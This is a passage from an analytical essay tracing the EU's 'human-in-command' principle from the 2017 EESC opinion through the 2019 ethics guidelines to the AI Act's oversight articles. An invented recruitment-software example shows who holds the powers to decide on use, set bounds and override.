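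In the example about discretion, too, the person who sets the levels decides how much freedom other people have when they work with the system. The draft had simply allowed the user to deviate from a recommendation. Under the definition, a manager in command of the payment software could set a level of discretion either by letting employees release any payment they judged harmless or by forbidding them to release any. The override example also allows for two people, one who ensures that an override exists and one who uses it.

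The Committee's use of the phrase included workers, and footnote 13 of the draft would have given them a right. The definition of human-in-command in the final guidelines mentions neither workers' autonomy nor their part in decisions. The guidelines do recommend informing and consulting workers, and letting them participate, when an organisation introduces AI, but they place this under stakeholder participation, which is part of the requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. An employer could therefore meet the definition of human-in-command without consulting its workers, though it would not be following the recommendation on stakeholder participation.

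| | Committee, May 2017 | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | A general approach to AI, undefined | Absent | One way of achieving human oversight, defined |
| Deciding whether to use AI | Someone must settle which decisions people may leave to AI | Consumers and users may opt out | A possible part of command, one situation at a time |
| Setting bounds | A code of ethics and safety requirements | Users set limits to a system's intervention | Command can include setting levels of human discretion |
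| Overriding | Human intervention where desirable or required | Users may deviate, and the checklist mentions a stop button | Command can include ensuring an override |
| Workers | Their autonomy and control are part of the phrase's meaning | A right to decide how AI operates at work, in a footnote | Outside the definition |

The first row shows that the guidelines clarified the principle but also reduced it from the Committee's general approach to one option on a list. The European Commission's official web page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, likewise lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches organisations can use to achieve proper oversight. A clinic could therefore choose human-in-the-loop, with a doctor confirming every diagnosis, and have nobody in command of the system as a whole.

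Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop describe where a person stands in relation to the running system, while human-in-command describes authority over its use. The three are not really alternatives, since a single organisation could have clerks in the loop, a supervisor on it and a director in command. Listing them together makes it easy to read them as a scale from more control to less. Human Rights Watch's categories did form such a scale, ending with out-of-the-loop weapons, but human-in-command does not imply weak control even though it now comes third in the list.

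### Less oversight, more testing

The passage on oversight ends with a rule about testing. If two AI systems are otherwise alike, the one that people are less able to oversee needs more thorough testing and tighter governance. The draft's version of this rule called for more extensive testing and stricter governance as people gave a system more autonomy.

The two versions can give opposite results. A network of speed cameras that issues fines by a fixed formula has almost no autonomy on the draft's five levels, but if it issues thousands of fines a day, nobody can check each one. The draft would have required little extra testing for it, while the final rule requires a good deal. For a laboratory robot that plans its own experiments but waits for a chemist to approve every step, the draft would have required more testing because of what the robot can do. Under the final rule, the chemist's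 approval is a reason to require less.

The final version suits the purpose of the guidelines better, because people can lose track of a simple machine as well as a clever one. But the oversight that a human "can exercise" depends on time, training and attention, which makes it harder to assess than the draft's measure, a system's autonomy, which engineers can examine. If the laboratory counts the chemist as an overseer but the chemist approves everything unread, the laboratory will test the robot less than it should. Human Rights Watch had seen the same problem in weapons that have an operator in name only.

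The rule also lets testing partly substitute for human control. This is sensible for an airbag, which has to inflate faster than anyone can decide, so engineers test it thoroughly. But neither version sets a minimum level of human oversight that testing cannot replace. The Committee's demand for control at all times would have set one if anyone had worked out what the demand meant.

### Did the phrase come from the Committee?

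The phrase entered the guidelines between the group's December draft and the text it delivered in March. Muller belonged to the group throughout, but these facts do not show who added the phrase.

The wording makes the Committee a likely source. "Human-in-command" is an unusual compound, and its definition repeats the "when and how" of Muller's 2017 explanation. Her "if" also appears there, as the decision not to use a system. The definition resembles her press statement more closely than the opinion on which the Committee voted, which makes Muller herself a more likely source than someone who had read the opinion in the Official Journal.

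Other facts fit this account less well. Muller had been in the group for almost six months when it published a draft without the phrase. She may have proposed it and failed to persuade the others, outside comments may have given her a chance to introduce it, or somebody else may have suggested it. The draft credits its ethical principles to AI4People, an academic project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the group. AI4People had surveyed earlier statements, including the Asilomar principles and those of a House of Lords committee. The group did not cite the Committee's opinion alongside these, and the draft mentions the Committee only as Muller's affiliation. According to Smuha, the group's first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, another body that advises the Commission. Its representative had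 presented the statement at the group's first meeting.

The term could have entered the guidelines by many routes, since the group had 52 members and more than 500 commenters. The group published a summary of the feedback and how it had responded, and the Commission released the comments of those who agreed to publication. A comment asking for human-in-command, or minutes of the February meetings, would be better evidence than similar wording.

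The group's rules called for adoption by consensus, so whoever proposed the phrase needed the other members to accept it. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha describes members repeatedly revising the wording until they found common ground. The wording "can include" seems like the result of such a process, though nothing shows that it was. According to the first page of the guidelines, members supported the document as a whole but did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

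The phrase therefore probably reached the guidelines from the Committee through Muller. The content is less likely to have come that way. The draft already included override, limits on a system's intervention and the freedom to refuse AI, though it worded them differently and applied them to different people. Along with the phrase, the group added oversight of a system's wider effects and the decision about when and how to use the system. Only the second addition has a clear parallel in what Muller said in 2017.

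### The Committee's reply

On 30 October 2019 the European Economic and Social Committee adopted *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), its opinion on the guidelines and on the Commission's communication about them, by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. This time the Commission had requested the opinion. Franca Salis-Madinier was the rapporteur. The opinion does not contain the phrase human-in-command, although the Committee had asked for the approach as recently as January.

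The Committee expresses the idea in other terms. It insists that trustworthy AI presupposes human control of machines, citing the 2017 opinion in a footnote. It also supports the Commission's approach of human oversight "as it has already stated in previous opinions". It thus treats oversight and its own older principle as the same thing, and does not address the differences between them, including that the definition no longer mentions the worker.

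The Committee asked for more than the definition on two points. It said people must remain free "in any event" to decide differently from the AI system, whereas the definition treats this freedom as only a possible part of command. It also said employers should inform and consult workers and their representatives before introducing systems likely to change how work is organised, supervised or evaluated. It did not revive the right to decide collectively from footnote 13.

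In a supplementary opinion on the car industry, printed with the main one, the Committee's commission on industrial change noted with approval that drivers in difficult conditions can easily switch off assistance systems and so retain control of the vehicle. It also believed that these systems reduce road deaths, and it warned that some drivers turn them off because they make driving more complicated. Drivers who do so have full command of the vehicle but may be less safe.

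The European Economic and Social Committee claimed less influence for itself than Muller had claimed for it in 2018. It was pleased that the Commission had adopted "some of the principles" it had originally raised, but did not name them. It doubted that oversight of AI systems would be enough to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, and wanted rules assigning responsibility to natural persons or legal entities. It also regretted that the Commission had not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, system security and liability.

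## What being in command requires, shown on one recruitment system

An invented example shows what each of the three powers involves. A firm advertises 40 customer service jobs and receives 2,000 applications. Software scores and ranks them all, and a recruiter sees the top 100 and chooses whom to interview. The other 1,900 applicants get a standard rejection once the firm has filled the jobs. Sixty of them were suitable, but the software ranked them low, mostly because of gaps in their employment.

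A person chooses everyone the firm interviews. It is less clear that anybody is in command of the software, because the three powers belong to different people, who use them at different times.

| Power | Who must hold it | When they use it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and when to use the software | The head of recruitment, with the directors' backing | Before buying it, and again before each vacancy opens | Whether the software ranks anyone |
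| Setting its bounds | The head of recruitment, with someone who can alter the settings | Before a ranking, and between one round of hiring and the next | Which files a person reads, and what the software may do alone |
| Overriding it | The recruiter | After the ranking, before invitations go out | What happens to the 100 people she sees |

A job description can give someone a power they have no means of using. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively.

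- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about their situation, including what the risks are and what would reduce them.
- Self-control: they can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: they want what their role requires, which for an overseer means reducing risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

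On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Sterz and colleagues wrote the conditions for overseers but consider them broad enough for many other roles, so the conditions can also be applied to a manager who decides whether to use the software at all.

### Deciding whether and when

The recruiter cannot hold this power, because the software has already ranked the applicants by the time she opens her 100 files. It belongs to someone who can choose another way of hiring, such as the head of recruitment. He might keep the software for customer service jobs but not use it when 25 people apply for a job as a lawyer, since the recruiter can read 25 files in a morning. He might also decide against it for jobs where the firm has never checked whether the people the software ranks highly do the job well.

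*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts this kind of decision first. For safety-critical uses such as military intervention, it recommends limiting where, when and how people may use AI, and only then placing a well-prepared human in the loop for the remaining uses. Recruitment is not safety-critical in that sense, but the same order makes sense there, because once the system has ranked 2,000 applications, somebody has to justify the extra work of reading them without the ranking.

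To decide sensibly, the head of recruitment needs to know how the software has performed on similar jobs and how much work hiring would take without it. One person would need about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks, to read all 2,000 applications at five minutes each. He also needs the authority to spend that time, and to refuse a department that wants its shortlist by Friday.

Suppose company policy lets him leave the software off for any vacancy, but the firm has since cut its recruiting staff to one. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a "pseudo-option", which only seems to give a person influence, from an option that is real but unattractive. Leaving the software off would mean four weeks of reading, which is unattractive but still a real option. If the firm must fill the jobs within two weeks and has nobody else to read the files, it becomes a pseudo-option. The firm will then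 have lost the power to leave the software off by cutting staff, which perhaps nobody there regarded as a decision about AI.

He has time to think, so self-control is unlikely to be the problem, but his intentions may be if the directors judge him on cost per hire. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes research by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals in recruitment and banking often put company interests before fairness. A manager with the same priorities could know that the software disadvantages some applicants and still use it for every job.

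### Setting bounds

The cut-off at 100 is a bound, even if the firm simply accepted the software's default. The head of recruitment could help suitable people whom no override could reach in two ways. He could add a rule that a person reads borderline files, meaning those ranked from 101 to 300. This would take the recruiter about 17 more hours, and if 35 of the 60 suitable people are in that band, she could find them but not the other 25. He could also have the software ignore gaps in employment, which might raise the ranking of some of those 25.

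To choose such bounds well, the head of recruitment has to know something about the applicants whose files nobody reads. The recruiter can find this out by reading a random sample of those files, but not by studying the top 100 more carefully. Reading 100 of the 1,900 takes a little over eight hours. She should find about three suitable people, which would suggest roughly 60 in the whole group, and the chance of finding none is only about 4%. Without such a sample, the head of recruitment can set the cut-off wherever he likes but doesn't know that he should move it.

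He sometimes lacks the causal power as well. If the provider has fixed the cut-off or the criteria, he can ask for a change or stop using the product, but he cannot set its bounds himself.

A bound can also look strict and achieve little. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid under the rule that the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. People set the ranking weights and can ask the reason for any decision. Suppose the recruitment firm copies the rule. The software puts all 2,000 applicants in a queue, the recruiter fills the jobs from the first 100, and the remaining 1,900 are still waiting when the jobs are gone. The software has rejected nobody, yet the outcome is the same as before. The rule protects those applicants only if somebody reads further down the queue before the jobs are filled.

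Sterz and colleagues see a use for software that selects which outputs a person reviews. In their hiring example, a tool identifies the applicants whom the AI has clearly evaluated fairly, so the overseer has fewer cases to examine. The invented firm's software also spares the recruiter from reviewing most of the files, but it sends her the applicants it rates highly, so most of its mistakes against applicants are in files she doesn't see.

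### Overriding

The recruiter can turn down the applicant in third place and invite the one in 97th. She can do nothing for the 60, and she does not know they exist. She therefore lacks both causal power and epistemic access, and on Sterz and colleagues' account she is not morally responsible for their rejection. Whoever set the cut-off may be responsible, if a sample would have revealed the problem. This matters because applicants who complain are likely to hear from the recruiter.

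Even among the 100, her power depends on how the firm organises her work. She needs the files as well as the scores, and enough time to read them. If the firm expects her to finish 100 files in a morning, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a person form a view of a case before seeing the system's output, because seeing the score first can draw their judgment towards it. They also warn that accountability can backfire. If the recruiter has to file a report whenever she departs from the ranking, she may accept a recommendation she doubts when she cannot put her doubt into words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system should not harm a person's career where managers measure throughput.

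Her duty as an HR manager to find the best candidates may also conflict with her duty as an overseer to reduce unfairness. Sterz and colleagues point out that this happens if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested how well people correct such systems. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a system built to be fair, others from a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised instead that participants largely ignored the advice, in line with their own discriminatory preferences, for instance by considering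 some nationalities more reliable than others. The two findings are compatible, since people can follow both systems equally rarely.

These professionals had the power to override the system and used it. Some may not have recognised the biased recommendations, and some seem to have lacked fitting intentions. According to the EU Policy Lab, the fair system reduced gender bias, although it did not remove the effect of people's own prejudices. The choice of system therefore helped where the human check had not. This is only one experiment with hypothetical stakes, but it suggests that a firm should not rely on its recruiter to make up for a bad choice of software.

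A firm could test its recruiter by planting an unqualified applicant near the top of the list and seeing whether the recruiter objects. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends in a non-binding guide that systems include a mode with forced errors, to find out how far people trust the system. The unqualified applicant would test only the override. To test the bounds, the firm would have to plant a strong application that the software ranks low and see whether it ever reaches a person.

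### Do the three approaches form tiers?

Some readers have taken the three approaches in the 2019 guidelines for a scale. The law firm Kramer Levin called them "different degrees of oversight". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches each approach to a level of risk, which it rates by how much a system's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. High risk calls for human-in-command, medium to medium-high risk for human-in-the-loop, and low to medium risk for human-on-the-loop. The scheme has practical appeal because no firm can check everything, and it makes sense to put people where mistakes do the most harm.

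But the examples do not separate the top tier from the one below it. Kandikatla and Radeljić class a system as human-in-command when software predicts safety risks in a clinical trial and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. They class another as human-in-the-loop when software screens people for a trial and a researcher reviews its selections. Both researchers check one output at a time. In a third example, also classed as human-in-command, a bank's loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision on each loan, but also controls when and how the bank uses AI and can pause it on finding systemic bias. These are two jobs, and in a large bank the person who decides on a single loan is unlikely to be able to suspend the lending software, while the people who can suspend it do not read loan files.

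If the recruitment firm applied the scheme by declaring its recruiter in command, she would still see only 100 files. She would also appear accountable for software she had not chosen. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves cite a warning that people placed in a decision process can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failures.

The tiers also have a gap at the bottom. Software that schedules patients' appointments needs only human-on-the-loop oversight under this scheme, with staff stepping in when something goes wrong, but somebody must still decide whether the clinic should use it.

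On the other reading, command concerns the whole system and the other two forms concern the decision cycle, so a firm can combine all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar division, using "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. It recommends layering the three forms according to the stakes, because each has a weakness. People who approve every case start to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, and people over the loop notice harm to individuals late. In the recruitment firm, the head of recruitment would approve the use of the software, an analyst would watch the rankings for anything odd, and the recruiter would decide on borderline files. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) similarly classes in-the-loop and on-the-loop control as direct, and control through a system's design as indirect.

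Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop differ in the degree of human control. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews in which practitioners generally kept people in the loop and expected them to move to a human-on-the-loop role later. One, speaking of the energy industry, described building up confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". Whoever decides that the human can step back exercises a different kind of authority, which the 2019 definition assigns to human-in-command, so degrees of control describe human-in-command poorly.

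The difference is easy to lose in practice. AESIA repeats the 2019 description of command almost word for word, but the only measure it lists for letting people decide not to use a system is called "Human in/on the loop".

### Oversight as on-the-loop involvement

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop, and works like a gate, if the process would not produce a decision without them. A person is on the loop, and works like a switch, if the process would produce a decision without them but they can prevent or change the result.

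The recruiter is in the loop for invitations, because none goes out until she approves it. If the software sent them at five o'clock unless she stopped it, she would be on the loop, even if her working day looked the same. She is neither in nor on the loop for the 1,900 rejections, because they happen without her and she cannot change them.

Baum and Laux then define human oversight as a form of on-the-loop involvement. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" a hundred times may do none of this. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the taxonomy, holds that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Limiting oversight to on-the-loop involvement departs from the 2019 guidelines, which count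 human-in-the-loop as one way to achieve it.

Baum and Laux would say that even a recruiter who reads every file carefully and catches mistakes has two roles that can conflict, because she checks a process she also helps to run. Where one person must do both, they recommend adding an independent overseer at another level. For this firm, that could be a colleague who samples the rejected files and is not responsible for delivering a shortlist.

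The taxonomy has no category called human-in-command, but it covers much of the idea under other names. Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement by time. Synchronous involvement means watching a system as it runs, asynchronous involvement means reviewing it afterwards, and anticipatory involvement means setting constraints in advance. The head of recruitment's review of last year's rankings is asynchronous. His rule that a person must read files 101 to 300 is anticipatory, provided he can revise it in light of the results. Stopping the software halfway through a round also counts as on-the-loop involvement, because the definition covers interventions in the process as well as in its outputs.

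Baum and Laux deliberately confine their taxonomy to systems in operation, so it leaves out the earlier choice to have software rank applicants at all. The lawyer's vacancy is a borderline case, because leaving the software off for one job is an intervention if the process is the firm's hiring as a whole, but not if each vacancy is a separate process. The taxonomy can therefore accommodate most of the 2019 definition, which also assumed an existing system, but not the "if" in Muller's 2017 explanation. A separate term is still useful for the decision whether to use a system at all.

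*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), by contrast, extends the loop to cover a system's requirements, design, deployment and governance. This includes the decision to use the software, but it also puts the head of recruitment, who chose the system, in the same category as the recruiter, who works through its list.

### The off-switch objection

The firm's managing director can cancel the software contract whenever he likes, but he has never seen a rejected application and does not know how the ranking works. If command means being able to decide whether to use a system, he has it, and so does almost anyone who pays for software. The principle would then change nothing, because nearly every firm already meets it.

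Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Humanwashing*. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing because people use it to suggest that a system is safe without showing what the human does or whether that helps. They also think the metaphor is wrong for decision systems. A robot's controller takes in information from sensors and sends instructions back, which makes a loop, but a decision about a job applicant does not normally return to where the information came from.

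The term "human-in-command" avoids the metaphor but can be misused in the same way, possibly more easily. An auditor can check whether the recruiter approved each invitation, but someone in command may have good reason to leave a system alone for years, which looks the same as neglect from outside.

The best reply is that the contract gives the managing director only the first of the four conditions. He can stop the software, but he does not know what would be a reason to stop it. One could ask him what finding would make him stop it and who would bring it to him. A head of recruitment can answer both questions after arranging a quarterly check of a sample of rejected files and deciding to suspend the software if more than five in 100 prove suitable. Wilson and colleagues propose similar questions: who is involved and where, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention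 has any real effect. The firm could support its answers with the results of its samples, the dates when it changed the bounds, and a list of jobs for which it chose not to use the software.

This does not settle how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their conditions by arguing that situations differ. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants it may be enough that a person can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not set a threshold, so a firm could still argue that a glance at the annual figures is enough for recruitment.

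The reply also goes beyond the policy documents, because neither the Committee nor the expert group made these four conditions part of human-in-command. The 2019 definition requires only the capability to oversee, so the managing director could answer that he can order a report at any time.

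## What the EU AI Act kept and what it left out

The 2019 guidelines were not legally binding. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The Commission expected these to make up 5 to 15% of the AI systems on the EU market, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act does not use the term "human-in-command". It keeps much of the principle's content, but spreads it over several articles and divides the powers among different people.

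### Four forms of oversight in the White Paper

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not explicitly mention human oversight, according to Griesel and Matschak (2025) in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. The strategy did include the idea that people should be able to retrace how a system reaches its decisions. Two months later, Muller set a similar condition for being "in command", which may partly explain why she thought the Commission had adopted her suggestions.

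The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020), which set out options for a future law, included human oversight among the requirements for high-risk uses. It adopted the account of oversight's purpose in the expert group's guidelines but left out their three approaches, giving instead four examples of what oversight could involve.

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect. Only a human, for instance, may reject an application for social security benefits.
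- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can deactivate it, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
- Designers impose limits in advance, so that the car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

Reviewing each benefits decision is human-in-the-loop oversight, and the stop button puts the passenger on the loop, as the weapons debate uses the term. The built-in limit on driving in fog sets bounds, which is one of the three powers, but the car's designers hold that power. None of the examples gives anyone the power to decide whether a benefits office should use such software at all. The Commission did not reject that power, since it described the list as non-exhaustive, but it was writing about systems it assumed people would use.

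### A question with four boxes

In July 2020 the expert group turned its guidelines into a questionnaire for organisations, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (AI HLEG, 2020). The group had tested an earlier version in the second half of 2019, partly through fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The final list repeats the 2019 definition of human-in-command. Organisations then select which of four descriptions fit their system: overseen by a human in the loop, overseen by a human on the loop, overseen by a human in command, and self-learning or autonomous.

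The instruction to "choose as many as appropriate" suggests that the three approaches are not a scale. It also lets a clinic answer the question by ticking only the box for self-learning systems, which describes the software and not its oversight.

The next question is whether the humans, including the human in command, have had specific training in oversight. The 2019 definition did not mention training. The list also covers a stop button and ways of detecting harmful effects, but not who the human in command is or whether that person has ever decided against using a system. A managing director who has an off switch but never looks at rejected applications could answer yes to the training question after an afternoon's course.

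Two other ideas from the AI HLEG's list reappear in the Act in a different form. The AI HLEG recommended that organisations carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before starting the questionnaire. It also treated over-reliance on AI as a threat to the user's autonomy and asked organisations for procedures to prevent it.

### Recital 27 and the words "if, when and how"

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Article 14 of its proposal already contained most of the present rules on oversight. Parliament and the Council softened the requirement that overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, so overseers now need to "properly understand" the relevant ones. In the negotiations, they also added a duty to appoint competent overseers and required some deployers to carry out an impact assessment.

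In June 2023 Parliament proposed a separate article setting out general principles for all AI systems, based on the expert group's seven requirements. Everyone covered by the Act would have had to make their best efforts to follow these principles. The final text moved them to recital 27. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves.

Recital 27 describes the seven principles as non-binding and offers them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. It defines human agency and oversight to mean that AI is a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and works in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee. It leaves out the three approaches. "A tool that serves people" is the closest the Act comes to the Committee's demand that machines remain machines, but a company does not break the law merely by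 disregarding that phrase.

Muller's phrase "if, when and how", which she had used about the use of AI in daily life, also appears in recital 73. The recital says that the overseer of a high-risk system should receive the guidance and information needed to decide "if, when and how to intervene". The phrase is too common to prove that anyone borrowed it, but its different use here illustrates how the idea had narrowed, because a person can only intervene in a system that already exists.

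### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons, meaning humans, not companies, can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The decision to buy a system comes before that period, so the article does not cover it.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a high-risk system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The 2019 guidelines allowed more testing to make up for less oversight. The Act sets a minimum that the guidelines lacked by making both compulsory for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot drop oversight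 because it has tested the product thoroughly.

Paragraph 3 determines how high the minimum is by requiring measures commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The expert group had used autonomy as its criterion in the draft of December 2018 and then dropped it, and the legislators brought it back as one of three factors. The provider may build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Because the provider identifies the measures in either case, a software company, for example, decides first which controls a hospital's staff will have.

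Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
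- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The power to decide not to use a system comes most clearly from human-in-command, because the Act and the 2019 definition both tie it to "any particular situation". The Act is stronger in one respect. The guidelines made non-use and override optional, but Article 14 requires that people be able to do both wherever appropriate and proportionate. If a hospital's admissions software were high-risk and nobody could reverse its decisions, its provider would have difficulty showing compliance.

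The Act leaves out the ability to oversee a system's wider effects, which the 2019 definition included. If every large employer in a town bought the same recruitment software and it marked people down for gaps in their employment, those people might not get an interview anywhere. The overseer at each firm would see a system working as its provider intended. She might suspect indirect discrimination, a fundamental rights issue, but paragraph 4 does not require that she be able to see the pattern across the town.

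Official readings of the article differ over how much of human-in-command it contains. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text with a short non-binding summary, describes people as able to "monitor, interpret, and override" a system and does not mention the decision not to use it. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, gives that decision more weight. Although the Act does not use the term human-in-command, AESIA's compliance guide describes it as the broadest level of oversight, in which a human has ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions, and says organisations must always take it into account.

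Only paragraph 5 legally requires a human in the loop. When a deployer uses remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the fields where such systems are most useful. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission wrote in April 2021 that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. The exception is consistent with this because one official could still make the decision, but it removes the second opinion where a mistake could lead to an arrest.

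### Giving the overseer authority

Article 14 deals mainly with what the provider must make possible, such as a stop button, but the button is of little use to an employee whose manager has forbidden her to press it. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues regard as conditions for effective oversight, although Article 26 does not expressly mention time, which the recruiter with 100 files needed most.

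Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system when it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk within the meaning of the Act. The deployer must also inform the provider and the authorities. Human-in-command had only ever been a power, with no duty to use it.

The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so it would apply to the invented firm with 2,000 applicants. If the firm named its recruiter as the overseer, she could override the ranking of the 100 applicants she sees but could not reverse the rejection of the other 1,900, which looks hard to reconcile with Article 14. The firm could give her access to the remaining files, or appoint a colleague to review a sample of them and reinstate suitable applicants. Neither article specifies how many of a system's outputs the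 overseer must be able to see, so a quarterly sample might be enough.

| Power | Where it sits in the Act | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and when to use AI | The bans in Article 5, the impact assessment in Article 27, and non-use "in any particular situation" in Article 14(4)(d) | Legislators for banned uses, the deployer for the rest, and the overseer in particular situations |
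| Setting its bounds | The measures in Article 14(3), and the duty in Article 26 to follow the provider's instructions | The provider first, then the deployer within those instructions |
| Overriding it | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), with the authority required by Article 26(2) | The overseer |

### Whether to use AI at all

In 2017 the Committee left open which decisions people may leave to AI. Article 5 of the AI Act partly answers that question by banning a short list of uses. These include social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated detrimental treatment, and systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not, for example, use AI to judge its staff's commitment by reading their moods from their faces, however well it trains the people who oversee the system. The Committee also called for a ban on autonomous weapons,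 but the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 5 further divides the decision to use an AI system when police want to identify people in public places in real time. In 2020 the European Commission had promised a broad debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification. The legislators settled on a ban with exceptions, for instance to find a missing person or prevent an imminent terrorist attack. Each member state decides whether to allow these exceptions, and even where they are allowed, police normally need a court or an independent authority to authorise each use beforehand.

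Article 27 covers some of the uses that Article 5 permits. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must describe how the system will be used and how often, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what will be done if that harm occurs. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

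The mortgage lender in the Committee's opinion would have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27, but the invented recruitment firm would not, unless it provided a public service. The AI HLEG had recommended such an assessment to every organisation that used its list. Article 27 also lacks a rule for what should follow the assessment. A lender that finds serious risks must explain how it would respond to them, but the assessment alone does not oblige it to abandon the system. Other laws may still forbid what it plans to do.

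The deployer decides whether to use most other systems. The Act does not require a care home to show that its residents would be better off with a lifting robot than with staff. The deployer can also refuse, as the AI HLEG noted with the example of technology firms that stayed out of facial recognition although no law banned it. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but the Act does not require their agreement.

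An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some protection to people subject to a system's decisions. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered how far a loan decision depended on an automated score, even where an employee could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met the AI Act's oversight requirements. If an overseer always follows the score, her power to override it may therefore not be enough to stop the decision counting as automated.

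The Act kept part of Muller's "if", because its bans settle whether some kinds of AI may be used at all. She had said that it was "up to us to decide", and an elected parliament represents "us" better than a company's board or an expert group does. A general duty to justify every use of AI would also cover spam filters and spelling checkers, adding work for little benefit. But the Act leaves a large gap between the banned uses and the trivial ones. A hospital can meet every requirement for a diagnostic system without ever asking whether it should use one, and outside Article 27 hardly anything in the Act would require it to ask.

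### Health, safety and rights, but not autonomy

The guidelines and the White Paper gave human autonomy as a reason for human oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act omits this reason, since Article 14(2) names only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The omission could matter to a warehouse picker if a system dictates every step of his shift. If the system is safe and treats everyone alike, an overseer may find none of the risks listed in Article 14(2). The Committee would have objected, because in 2017 it counted the worker's own autonomy and control as part of human-in-command.

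One reply is that fundamental rights already protect much of a person's autonomy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes human dignity, private life and fair working conditions, and a system that tracked the picker's every movement might infringe all three. Risks to health or rights are also easier to identify than a loss of autonomy, which almost any useful machine causes to some extent. A satnav, for example, chooses the route, and few drivers mind. But the picker would still have to show that his complaint falls under one of these rights, and having little say over how he works may not be enough.

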